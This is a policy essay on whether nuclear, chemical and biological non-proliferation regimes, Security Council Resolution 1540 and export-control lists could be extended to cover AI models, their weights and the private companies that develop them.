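# Extending non-proliferation regimes to software, AI models and the companies that build them

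## How non-proliferation regimes work and how they treat software

Non-proliferation is the effort to stop the spread of weapons and of the ability to make them. A non-proliferation regime is the set of instruments used to do this for one class of weapons: treaties, Security Council resolutions, informal groups of exporting states, and the national laws that implement them. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* stresses that such regimes combine binding agreements with looser practices such as information-sharing.

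Non-proliferation regimes exist for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for missiles and, in a weaker form, for conventional arms. States built most of them between 1968 and 2004, largely with physical goods in mind. Private companies make advanced AI and provide it as files and as services over the internet. Several proposals would extend the existing regimes to cover it. Their prospects depend a good deal on how the regimes already work, including how they treat software, which they have covered for decades.

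### Treaties, a resolution and four supplier groups

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, is the centre of the nuclear regime. It sets different rules for the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) and for all other parties. Under Article I, the five may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state without them to get them. All other parties promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept "safeguards", which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons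 unless the material comes under safeguards.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The terms are unequal. The five nuclear-weapon states open selected facilities to inspection under voluntary agreements, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular items.

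The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban the weapons for all their parties, without such a division. To enforce its ban, the chemical convention has its own organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, whose inspectors visit industrial plants, while the biological convention has no inspectorate.

These three treaties bind only the states that join them, and they mainly cover what states do. The Security Council addressed both limits in 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and related materials, from non-State actors (people or entities that act without the lawful authority of any state), and to have national laws for that purpose.

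Customs officers need to know which pumps, alloys and chemicals a phrase like "especially designed or prepared" covers. Four supplier groups, which are informal and made up mostly of exporting states, write the lists that specify them.

| Supplier group | Participants | What its control lists cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use goods that a nuclear weapons programme could use |
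| Australia Group | 43 | Chemicals, pathogens and the equipment to make or handle them |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | Missiles, drones and their components |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods from machine tools to electronics |

An item is "dual-use" if it has both civilian and military or weapons uses. None of the four groups can bind its members. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a change, as Russia has done in Wassenaar. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the groups still made incremental updates to their lists in 2025.

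The lists become legally binding when governments copy them into law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) merges the lists of all four groups with the controls of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the merged list applies directly in every EU member state. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) has marks in the margin showing which regime an entry comes from. Some states outside the groups also borrow the text. The United Arab Emirates does not belong to Wassenaar, but the UAE Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) reproduces Wassenaar's general note on software. China does not belong to Wassenaar either. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page lists the United States, Russia, India and Japan among the participating states.

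In outline, an exporter compares its product with the control list. If the product matches an entry, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials look at who will receive the product and what they will use it for before deciding whether to grant the licence.

### The preventive logic, with uranium as the example

Non-proliferation regimes control the means of making a weapon, whereas criminal law mostly applies after a harmful act. This only works if the weapon requires an input that is scarce, that outsiders can detect, and that a weapon-maker cannot easily replace. Authorities can then license or inspect that input, and they have a chance of noticing its diversion before a weapon exists.

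Enriched uranium fits these conditions about as well as any material. Natural uranium contains roughly 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapon designers want around 90 per cent. To reach that level, a state needs cascades of centrifuges, often thousands of machines, with rotors and bearings that few firms can make. The product is radioactive, and inspectors can weigh it. A bomb-maker without highly enriched uranium needs plutonium, which is produced in reactors that are hard to hide.

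The inspection system is based on a quantity and a time. The quantity, called a "significant quantity", is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of reactor-fuel uranium enriched to 5 per cent.

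This "conversion time" is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for its oxide, one to three months if it is in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the conversion plants exist and that the rest of the bomb is built and tested. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time. A store of weapon-grade metal therefore needs far more frequent visits than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

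Bookkeeping connects one visit to the next. For each plant and each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. The method relies on the fact that a kilogram of uranium cannot be in two places at once, so removing it leaves a shortfall in the accounts. A state can try to disguise the shortfall by methods listed in the glossary, such as using dummy fuel assemblies, borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection, falsifying records, and diverting small amounts over a whole accounting period.

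These safeguards have gaps. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often take it for that. The IAEA uses a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4. Adopting the lower number would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and Moore calls the agency chronically underfunded, so the threshold reflects budgets and politics as well as physics. Safeguards also used to concentrate on the material that states had declared, but control of a scarce input fails if there is a second supply that nobody is counting. After undeclared nuclear work was discovered in some states, Iraq above all, the IAEA spent much of the 1990s expanding its focus to a state's nuclear activities as a whole. In 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors more information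 and access.

### The peaceful-uses bargain and the general-purpose criterion

States without nuclear weapons accepted restraint and inspection in return for access to nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article III requires the IAEA to apply safeguards in a way that does not hamper economic development. Article VI commits every party, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

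*Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's treaty office, the National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the parties' duties as both negative and positive: they must refrain from chemical weapons activities, and they must destroy existing capability and encourage peaceful chemistry. Under an AI regime, states that give up a capability or let others inspect it would also want to know what they get in return.

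A bargain of this sort needs a way to tell peaceful use from weapons use when the material is the same. The nuclear regime can largely do this by measuring how much material there is, how enriched it is and where it is kept. Chemists work with far too many substances for that, and some of the dangerous ones are everyday goods. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. In the OPCW's published text, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the stated purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and the Biological Weapons Convention has its own form of it.

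The general-purpose criterion does not go out of date. If a chemist invents a new nerve agent tomorrow, its use as a weapon is already illegal, without any amendment. The supplier groups' control lists do go out of date, because a new item generally stays outside them until every member agrees to add it, but an exporter can check a product against them in an afternoon. The general-purpose criterion is harder to apply because someone has to establish intention, which no instrument can measure.

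### Software and knowledge under the existing rules

The nuclear regime has covered knowledge from the beginning, at least on paper. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist a weapons programme "in any way", which rules out supplying drawings or sending an engineer as well as supplying a centrifuge. Safeguards, however, apply to nuclear material, so inspectors account for uranium but do not check for transfers of know-how.

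The export-control definitions that matter most are those in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), because so many national laws repeat them. "Software" is a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into a form it can execute. "Technology" is "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of a product. It includes technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, tables and manuals. It also includes technical assistance, such as training, consulting and working knowledge, so a person can transfer technology by explaining something over the telephone.

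These controls mostly depend on hardware. *Export Controls and Intangible Goods*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes Wassenaar as a regime built for the hardware age, which at first covered software mainly where it related directly to a controlled object. Two tests decide whether software is closely enough related to such an object, and a single machine can illustrate both. The list controls certain tape-laying machines, which place strips of composite material along five or more coordinated axes to build airframes and missile structures.

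- Software needs a licence if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of the listed item. The program that steers the tape-laying machine's axes qualifies. An ordinary operating system that happens to run on the same controller does not.
- Technology needs a licence if it is "required", which the list defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". Know-how about coordinating five axes would count, and general advice on keeping a factory floor clean would not. Required technology stays under control even if the recipient means to apply it to some unlisted machine.

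The Wassenaar list defines "required" but not "specially designed". Some governments interpret the latter term strictly and others leniently, as Kolja Brockmann notes in a SIPRI analysis of how export controls apply to AI.

The controls exempt some software and information. Software is exempt if shops sell it to the public without restriction and the buyer can install it without much help, but this exemption does not cover encryption and other information-security products. Software and technology are both exempt when they are "in the public domain", meaning available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination"; copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Technology is also exempt if it is basic scientific research, which seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles with no particular practical aim. These exemptions protect ordinary commerce and science, but they also mean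 that publishing an item can remove it from control. This is odd for a regime meant to prevent spread, but it was tolerable as long as people who read a published paper still lacked the necessary equipment, such as a centrifuge.

Wassenaar's members have also listed some software in its own right. CSIS cites controls on air traffic control software and programs for designing advanced chips, and controls relating to "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside instructions. CSIS treats the chip-design entry as a sign of movement towards controlling intangible goods for their own sake.

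Catch-all controls require an exporter to get a licence for an unlisted item because of where it is going or what the recipient will do with it. Brockmann describes two usual triggers: the item is meant for a weapon of mass destruction or the missile that would carry one, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Catch-all controls are the closest thing in export law to the general-purpose criterion, and they share its weakness, which is that somebody has to know or suspect the item's purpose.

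In principle, export controls can apply to software however it is delivered. An intangible transfer is the passing of software or technical knowledge by electronic or personal means, with no physical shipment. Wassenaar's members have agreed that national law should allow controls on transfers of listed software and technology by any means, including at a minimum "electronic media, fax or telephone". Their statement covers only transfers from one country to another, but American law goes further. Under its "deemed export" rule, a person who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made an export to that national's country. A conversation in a Californian laboratory may therefore need a licence even though nothing has crossed a border.

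Controls are harder to enforce on software because officers can open a crate at a port but have no equivalent for an email. According to Brockmann, authorities depend on audits and digital forensics, usually after the transfer has happened. In *Intangible Threats*, Montiel (2025) mentions Jonathan Yet Wing Soong, who passed specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with ties to China's military, and observes that such a transfer need happen only once. The recipient keeps the knowledge and can pass it on.

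### The parts of an AI system

An AI system consists of several components that export law treats differently. The algorithm is the general procedure by which a computer learns patterns from examples. The training data are those examples, such as text, images and measurements. During training, the computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. The weights store what the model has learned. Training and running a large model both require many specialised chips. Many users never handle any of these components because they have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

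Algorithms, data and weights are information, and anyone who holds them can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a drive from an ordinary electronics shop, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer it in under half an hour. Chips are harder to copy because someone who has the design must still manufacture them, which is difficult. CSIS points out that cloud computing is also physically limited, since a given stock of processors can do only so much at once. Users with hosted access receive answers but no copy of the model, and the provider can monitor the traffic or cut it off.

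According to Brockmann, algorithms, training data and finished models could all conceivably count as technical data, and may also fall under software controls. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would rarely be "required" for any listed item. Data selected and labelled for a particular military task, and models trained on them, are easier to classify because the preparation shows the developer's purpose. A general-purpose model fits the two tests poorly because its developer did not specially design it for a missile or a centrifuge, even if it could help with either. The public-domain exemption would ordinarily apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and pass on.

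Copying also defeats material accounting, because the original file of weights stays where it was. In the IAEA's formula, the closing stock would equal the opening stock after a complete theft, and the material unaccounted for would be zero. A thief needs only one copy, so there is no significant quantity to accumulate, and the equivalent of conversion time is the time it takes to load the file onto adequate hardware. Nobody can recall the copy either. The Stimson Center's review of cyber arms control records a similar objection about digital tools, that destroying one achieves little when its owner can regenerate it. The hardware remains scarce and countable, so the preventive logic applies much more readily to chips than to weights.

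The regimes were also designed to deal with states. Governments are the parties to the NPT and the members of the supplier groups, and the IAEA negotiates its agreements with them. This suited an industry in which the state owned the enrichment plant or licensed it closely, so a government that signed an agreement could usually carry it out. But private companies train the leading AI models, decide whether to publish the weights and who gets hosted access, and may know what a model can do long before any ministry does. Resolution 1540 reaches private actors through national law, for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Export law binds companies directly, though Brockmann suspects that some companies and researchers do not realise they are exporters. It ordinarily applies to transfers to a foreign country or a foreign person, and a company makes no such transfer if it trains a dangerous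 model, keeps it in its home country and shares it only with citizens of that country.

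## Widening Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover AI

Resolution 1540 goes further than export law, because it also obliges states to control dangerous items at home. It binds every member of the United Nations, including the many that belong to no supplier group. This makes it an obvious candidate for extending non-proliferation rules to AI companies. Clara Punzi of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and Beatrice Nicolini of the Catholic University in Milan propose widening it. Both think that it largely leaves out AI. The text gives states more room to include AI than either of them suggests, but it leaves the decision to each state.

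### What the resolution requires

According to the International Peace Institute (2012), the United States and the United Kingdom sponsored the resolution because they believed that international law did not deal with terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In late 2003, it emerged that the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had been selling nuclear information, materials or technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The early drafts were mainly a counter-proliferation initiative. According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, they became a more focused code of conduct that the Council's five permanent members could accept.

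The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds states without their having to sign or ratify anything. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) contains three main obligations:

- States must not support non-State actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
- States must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using these weapons and their means of delivery. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.
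- States must set up domestic controls to stop the weapons from spreading, including controls over "related materials". They must account for such items and keep them secure at every stage from production to transport, police their borders, and run export controls backed by penalties.

A footnote to the resolution defines three terms. A non-State actor is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. Means of delivery are missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use these weapons or their means of delivery, and that are on a national control list or are covered by a relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement.

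The ban on support and the duty to pass criminal laws cover only weapons and their means of delivery. The duty to set up domestic controls also covers related materials, so the legal position of an AI model depends mostly on how the resolution defines "related materials".

The resolution requires every state to have some form of export and border control but does not specify which technologies these controls should cover, according to *UNSCR1540 Operative Paragraph 3* (2024) by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. The WTO adds that each state may adopt the control lists it considers appropriate. Kazakhstan, for example, based its national list on those of the four supplier groups, according to its report to the Council committee that monitors the resolution (United Nations, 2019).

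### What later resolutions added

The Council has addressed the transfer of knowledge several times but has not made controls on it compulsory. Resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), urged states to "control access to intangible transfers of technology". The Council made the same point two years later in the preamble of Resolution 1977.

Resolution 2325 (UN Security Council, 2016) has a separate paragraph on intangible transfers, which "encourages" states, "as appropriate", to control these transfers and access to "information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction". "Encourages" is weaker than the "urges" of 2009, and unlike "decides", neither word creates a duty. The Council also called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they implement 1540, and on those that still lacked control lists to start developing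 them. It asked the committee to take note of how non-State actors exploit such advances. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, one speaker, Brian Finlay, cited illicit intangible transfers as a sign that globalisation had changed what drives proliferation.

The obligations in Resolution 1540 have no end date, but the committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, after Resolution 2663 extended it (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons*, 2022). The committee must carry out two comprehensive reviews in that period. The first, due before December 2027, is the next scheduled opportunity to raise AI.

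### The argument that AI falls outside the resolution

Resolution 1540 does not mention artificial intelligence, software, algorithms or cloud computing, and Beatrice Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that its existing terms cannot be read to include them. In her view, AI is not a means of delivery, because it does not carry or disperse anything but improves the systems that do. Nor is it a related material, because that category has always meant items such as precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. She adds that states have never treated AI systems as covered. Even if the terms were read more broadly, customs inspections, satellite images and material accounting could not detect a download.

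Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, disagrees with Nicolini and counts an AI system as a means of delivery if it is autonomous and designed to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Their disagreement is smaller than it looks. Punzi is right about a drone built to spray nerve agent, because it is an unmanned system specially designed for that use, whatever guides it. But the guidance software on its own is a component, and Nicolini has the better argument there.

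Punzi worries mainly that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technology, because its provisions refer to items with the specific purpose of spreading these weapons. That restriction applies only to means of delivery, which must be "specially designed". The resolution covers related materials if someone could use them for a weapon. Nicolini herself counts fermenters, which drug companies and breweries use every day, among the equipment it covers.

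Nicolini's reading of "related materials" is also too narrow. The definition includes technology alongside materials and equipment, and it depends on lists outside the resolution that states can lengthen whenever they like. A lawyer could argue that model weights are software and so fall outside the definition, because it mentions only technology and control lists usually treat "software" and "technology" as separate categories. But the definition leaves "technology" undefined, and Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI thinks trained models could conceivably count as technical data, which is a form of technology.

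A government could therefore put an AI model on its national control list because the model could help someone design a biological weapon. The model would then probably count as a related material, and the government would have to make sure that its holders kept it secure. This requires no amendment to the resolution. But if neither the government nor a relevant multilateral arrangement lists the model, the duty to control related materials does not apply to it. Nicolini is right that no state has to cover AI, but her conclusion that the resolution cannot include AI without substantial amendment is too strong.

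### A model that helps design a pathogen

A company might train a model on biological data to help researchers develop vaccines, and the same model could suggest changes that would make a virus spread more easily. How far Resolution 1540 applies depends on who does what with the model.

A terrorist group that uses an AI model to make a biological weapon breaks criminal laws that Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have. Those laws apply equally if the group uses a textbook or hires a microbiologist. They must also prohibit assistance, which includes knowingly supplying a model for that purpose.

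The state's duty is less clear before anyone has planned to build a weapon, such as when a company has trained a model for medical research and keeps the weights on its own servers. The state must control the model only if it is a "related material", which in practice means that it is on a control list. If it is, the state must ensure that the company secures the weights against hackers and dishonest employees during production, use and storage, even if the company never exports them. This would fill the gap in export law for models that stay in the country.

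If the state kept the usual public-domain exemption, it would lose control of the model as soon as the company published the weights. To prevent this, it would need a special rule requiring the company to get permission before publishing.

The answers users receive through hosted access could well be what Resolution 2325 calls "information that could be used for weapons of mass destruction". The 2016 wording fits modern AI surprisingly well, but it only encourages states to act.

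The resolution thus covers the criminal at the end of the process in every country, but the model at the beginning only in countries that choose to list it. Non-proliferation is supposed to work at that early stage.

### Targeting software and the Kargu-2

By contrast, software that recognises vehicles in a camera image and steers a small drone carrying explosives into them generally falls outside Resolution 1540, because the explosive is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon and nobody specially designed the drone to deliver one. A militia that uses the software may commit many crimes, but the resolution does not require states to outlaw any of them. The software could become a related material if a state listed it and someone could also use it to guide a drone built to spray a chemical agent. The legal basis for control would then be this possible chemical use, which has little to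 do with why people worry about such software.

Nicolini's main evidence for reform is nevertheless a conventional weapon of this sort, the Kargu-2. It is a small Turkish loitering munition, a drone that can wait in the air for a target and then dive into it. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which reported on breaches of the UN arms embargo, placed it in the fighting there in 2020. That March, forces affiliated with the UN-recognised Government of National Accord began an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. According to the panel, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel wrote that these autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

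There is little evidence for the common claim that this episode was the first time an autonomous weapon attacked humans on its own. The Kargu-2 also has a manual mode (KPBS 2021), and the panel described no specific strike in which the drone chose its own target. According to a press article in the ICRC casebook on the law of war, the panel never explicitly said that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. The article applies the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's text the phrase directly follows a sentence about Pantsir air-defence missile systems and appears to refer to losses of those systems.

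Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* questions how the panel could have known that the drones were flying autonomously. Its members worked mostly at a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and relied on testimony and social media. The article argues that it is hard to see how anyone could establish autonomous flight without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals.

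Nicolini and the panel also differ on who used the weapon. Nicolini attributes it to Libyan militias and concludes that a state-made AI weapon had reached non-State actors. The panel placed it on the side of the recognised government, which had support from Turkish military advisers. The panel's loose term "affiliated forces" may well include militias, but fighters on that side were at least arguably acting under the lawful authority of a state. If so, they were not non-State actors as Resolution 1540 defines them.

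Even if the drone did act alone, the case is weak evidence for changing a resolution on weapons of mass destruction. The Kargu-2 carried conventional explosives, and the Council's binding arms embargo already prohibited sending it to Libya. The panel listed the transfer as a violation and named Turkey as responsible. Since Turkey ignored a rule that plainly applied to it, a second Council rule aimed at non-State actors would not obviously have changed its behaviour.

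The pathogen case is a much better reason for reform, but Nicolini explicitly sets aside AI's contribution to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to study AI as a threat in its own right. Punzi does discuss that contribution, arguing that new technologies can lower the technical barriers to these weapons. She notes that AI-assisted weapon-making was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework of late 2023. OpenAI then rated the risk as low, meaning its models offered roughly what a search engine did. That rating is now three years old and applied to far weaker models.

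### Whether an AI company is a non-State actor

A private company is an "entity", so whether it is a non-State actor depends on what it is doing and on whose authority. A defence contractor that builds nuclear missiles for its government acts under the lawful authority of a state, unlike a firm that secretly makes parts for a terrorist group's chemical weapons. The resolution does not cover training a general-purpose AI model in itself, so for most AI companies the question does not arise. If a state listed a model and required a licence to hold it, only a company with the licence would have a good claim to lawful authority. The footnote does not settle whether simply running a legal business is enough to count as acting under that authority.

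The resolution was written with private firms in mind. The Nautilus Institute's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes it as a response to non-State actors as both suppliers and recipients. But a state does not have to classify a company as a non-State actor to regulate it because, as Chatham House points out, states must set up domestic controls on weapons and related materials no matter who holds them. The resolution binds companies only indirectly, through national law, and calls on states to inform industry of its obligations.

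If the Council added AI to the list of prohibited weapons, every state would have to prohibit non-State actors from making or owning whatever the definition covered. Nicolini defines an AI-enabled weapon broadly, to include any weapon or other system in which AI performs or supports an important function such as navigation, surveillance or the choice of targets. Read literally, this could cover a farmer's camera drone. Punzi's suggestion that generative AI might itself become a weapon of mass destruction by spreading convincing falsehoods raises a similar difficulty. A resolution based on that idea would put chatbots under the same prohibition as chemical weapons. Naming certain AI models as related materials would make far more sense, because states would then have to control them but would not have to ban private companies from making them.

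### The case for reform, and the choice of instrument

The strongest argument for acting through the Security Council is that it can bind every state, which neither a supplier group nor a treaty can do. Resolution 1540 leaves each state free to decide what to list. Suppose the United Kingdom lists a model that can design pathogens and makes its developer guard the weights. Another developer could train an equivalent model in a country that lists nothing, or a thief could copy the British weights to a server there, and that country would have no duty under 1540 to secure them. Since a copied model works as well as the original, strict rules in one country offer limited protection while other countries have no rules.

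Extending Resolution 1540 to AI would build on an existing system. States already report to the 1540 committee, and many have passed laws to implement the resolution. Delay also has drawbacks. A United Nations report on science and technology records continuing concern that new developments are outpacing the rules meant to manage their risks.

One of Nicolini's two proposals is to amend Resolution 1540. The Council would add AI, autonomous systems, machine-learning algorithms, AI-enabled weapons and AI-based cyber tools to the resolution's definitions, and extend the committee's mandate to digital technologies. States would have to pass laws on AI-enabled weapons and report on private AI development that bears on national security. The advantages, she argues, are that the framework already exists worldwide, states understand its obligations, and the Council would avoid the political complications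 of drafting a new resolution. But she expects technologically advanced states to resist, and sees a risk of stretching the resolution beyond its original purpose. The non-proliferation researcher Hyuk Kim similarly worries that reform would shift the resolution's focus from non-State actors to states.

Nicolini's other option is a separate resolution on emerging technologies. It would regulate dual-use software and algorithms, and require states to control access to the cloud computing that developers use to train AI. It would also create international oversight of private developers and set standards for human oversight of AI and for military uses of data and models. The Council could design it around current threats and leave the structure of 1540 intact. But Nicolini notes that it would need consensus in the Council and could take years to negotiate.

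Amending Resolution 1540 and adopting a separate resolution differ less politically than she suggests. The Council can amend a resolution only by adopting another one, so under the UN Charter either option would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Amending 1540 would save drafting work, but it would also reopen an agreed text, which any permanent member could then try to weaken.

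A more modest reform would leave the definitions unchanged. The Council could require states to control intangible transfers, which it only encouraged in 2016, and to consider whether particular AI models belong on their control lists. The resolution would still be about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and would not cover conventional drones. Punzi wants the Council to go further and explicitly mention AI's effect on these weapons. She also recommends guidelines for implementing the new provisions, which would be just as useful under the modest reform. Some of the groundwork exists in UNICRI's *Fourth issue of 1540 Compass* (2025), from a journal on implementing the resolution, which covers AI's role in proliferation by non-State actors and ways AI could help states comply.

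Even modest changes have been hard to agree on. In the committee's last comprehensive review, in 2022, members disagreed over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, among other things, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022). China and Russia opposed major changes to the committee's mandate or working methods, while the United Kingdom, the United States and Mexico wanted more substantial measures. The final recommendations were fairly general. India welcomed the new mandate's attention to emerging technologies, and at the same meeting China defended developing countries' right to peaceful technology.

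Agreement on technology has not become much easier since. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Council was preparing its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over new language on technology, among other things. In November the Council debated AI and war. Global Issues listed targeting, drones and disinformation as the subjects, and Secretary-General António Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future". These are mostly conventional uses of AI, to which Resolution 1540 is least suited.

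## Adding AI models and algorithms to export-control lists

Under Resolution 1540, a state's duty to secure an AI model at home depends largely on whether the model is on a control list. Governments can change these lists without a new treaty. The supplier groups revise them by agreement, and a government that does not want to wait can add an entry to its own list. Licensing offices and penalties already exist, and many exporters employ people to classify products. A licence requirement is also less restrictive than a ban, because officials can approve a model for a Japanese hospital and refuse the same model to a missile institute.

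Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia can block new entries, and the most ambitious attempts to list AI have come from individual countries: an American rule of January 2025 and a Chinese draft of October 2026. An entry has to let an exporter work out whether a particular file needs a licence, and it has proved hard to write one for AI that does.

### Algorithms, data and models under the existing tests

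The existing lists control software that is "specially designed" for a listed item and technology that is "required" for the item's controlled performance. Kolja Brockmann, in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, suggests that both tests could be applied to AI by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Developers first define what the model should do, then collect and prepare training data, choose a learning method, and train the model.

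The learning method and the raw data rarely provide much evidence, so most of it comes from how developers select and label the data. The finished model has characteristics from all the earlier stages, and the exporter assesses how much those characteristics help someone develop, produce or use a listed item.

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on ten million everyday photographs to tell bicycles from dogs and lorries. The algorithm is in textbooks, the photographs have no connection to any item on a control list, and the model was not designed for such an item. The company can normally export the algorithm, the photographs and the model without a licence.

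The company then retrains the classifier on 20,000 aerial infrared images that analysts have labelled as tanks, missile launchers or radar vehicles. The algorithm has not changed and still needs no licence, but the labelled images may need one, because Wassenaar's munitions list includes military systems for acquiring, recognising and identifying targets. If such a system reaches its performance because of the labels, the data set is "required" technology. If the company retrained the model for use in such a system, the model is "specially designed" software.

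The two versions of the classifier could have the same number of weights and the same file size, so an official would learn very little from comparing the files. The evidence of each version's purpose is in the development record, meaning the stated goals, the labels and the contract. Brockmann points out that many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary dataset, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

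The method is much less effective if different organisations carry out the two stages. A foreign military laboratory could lawfully obtain the general classifier and retrain it on its own images. Brockmann accepts that off-the-shelf models may end up in military systems, and that controlling every transfer of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

### Brockmann's proposed reforms

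Brockmann suggests four changes:

- States could say more clearly which end uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Existing treaties make the answer clear for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no convention identifies the conventional military or security uses that are too dangerous to license.
- Governments could publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models count as "required" or "specially designed". This would help exporters comply and reduce differences between countries.
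- Wassenaar or the EU could add entries for particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make data sets and models easier to classify.
- States could extend military end-use controls beyond embargoed countries to other high-risk destinations and users, including those likely to use AI in serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.

Guidance is probably the easiest option to adopt, since a government can write it alone. But it would not do much about general-purpose models, because a clearer definition of "specially designed" would mostly confirm that a chatbot does not meet it.

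Wider end-use controls would help with a foreign laboratory that retrains a model itself, because they depend on who receives the model, not on why someone built it. But they require the exporter to know its customer, and a developer who publishes weights does not know who will download them.

A new list entry could cover a general-purpose model whatever its developer intended, and would probably also trigger the duties under Resolution 1540. New entries are therefore the most important of the four reforms for non-proliferation and the hardest to write.

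### Two narrow precedents

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, listed a type of software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The entry covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common kind of image-recognition model, for this purpose. A program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

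- It gave the user a graphical interface for marking examples and counter-examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
- It reduced variation among the examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on the examples and counter-examples.
- It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS used a temporary category that lets it list a technology quickly while the United States seeks agreement from other countries. In January 2021 it extended the entry for another year.

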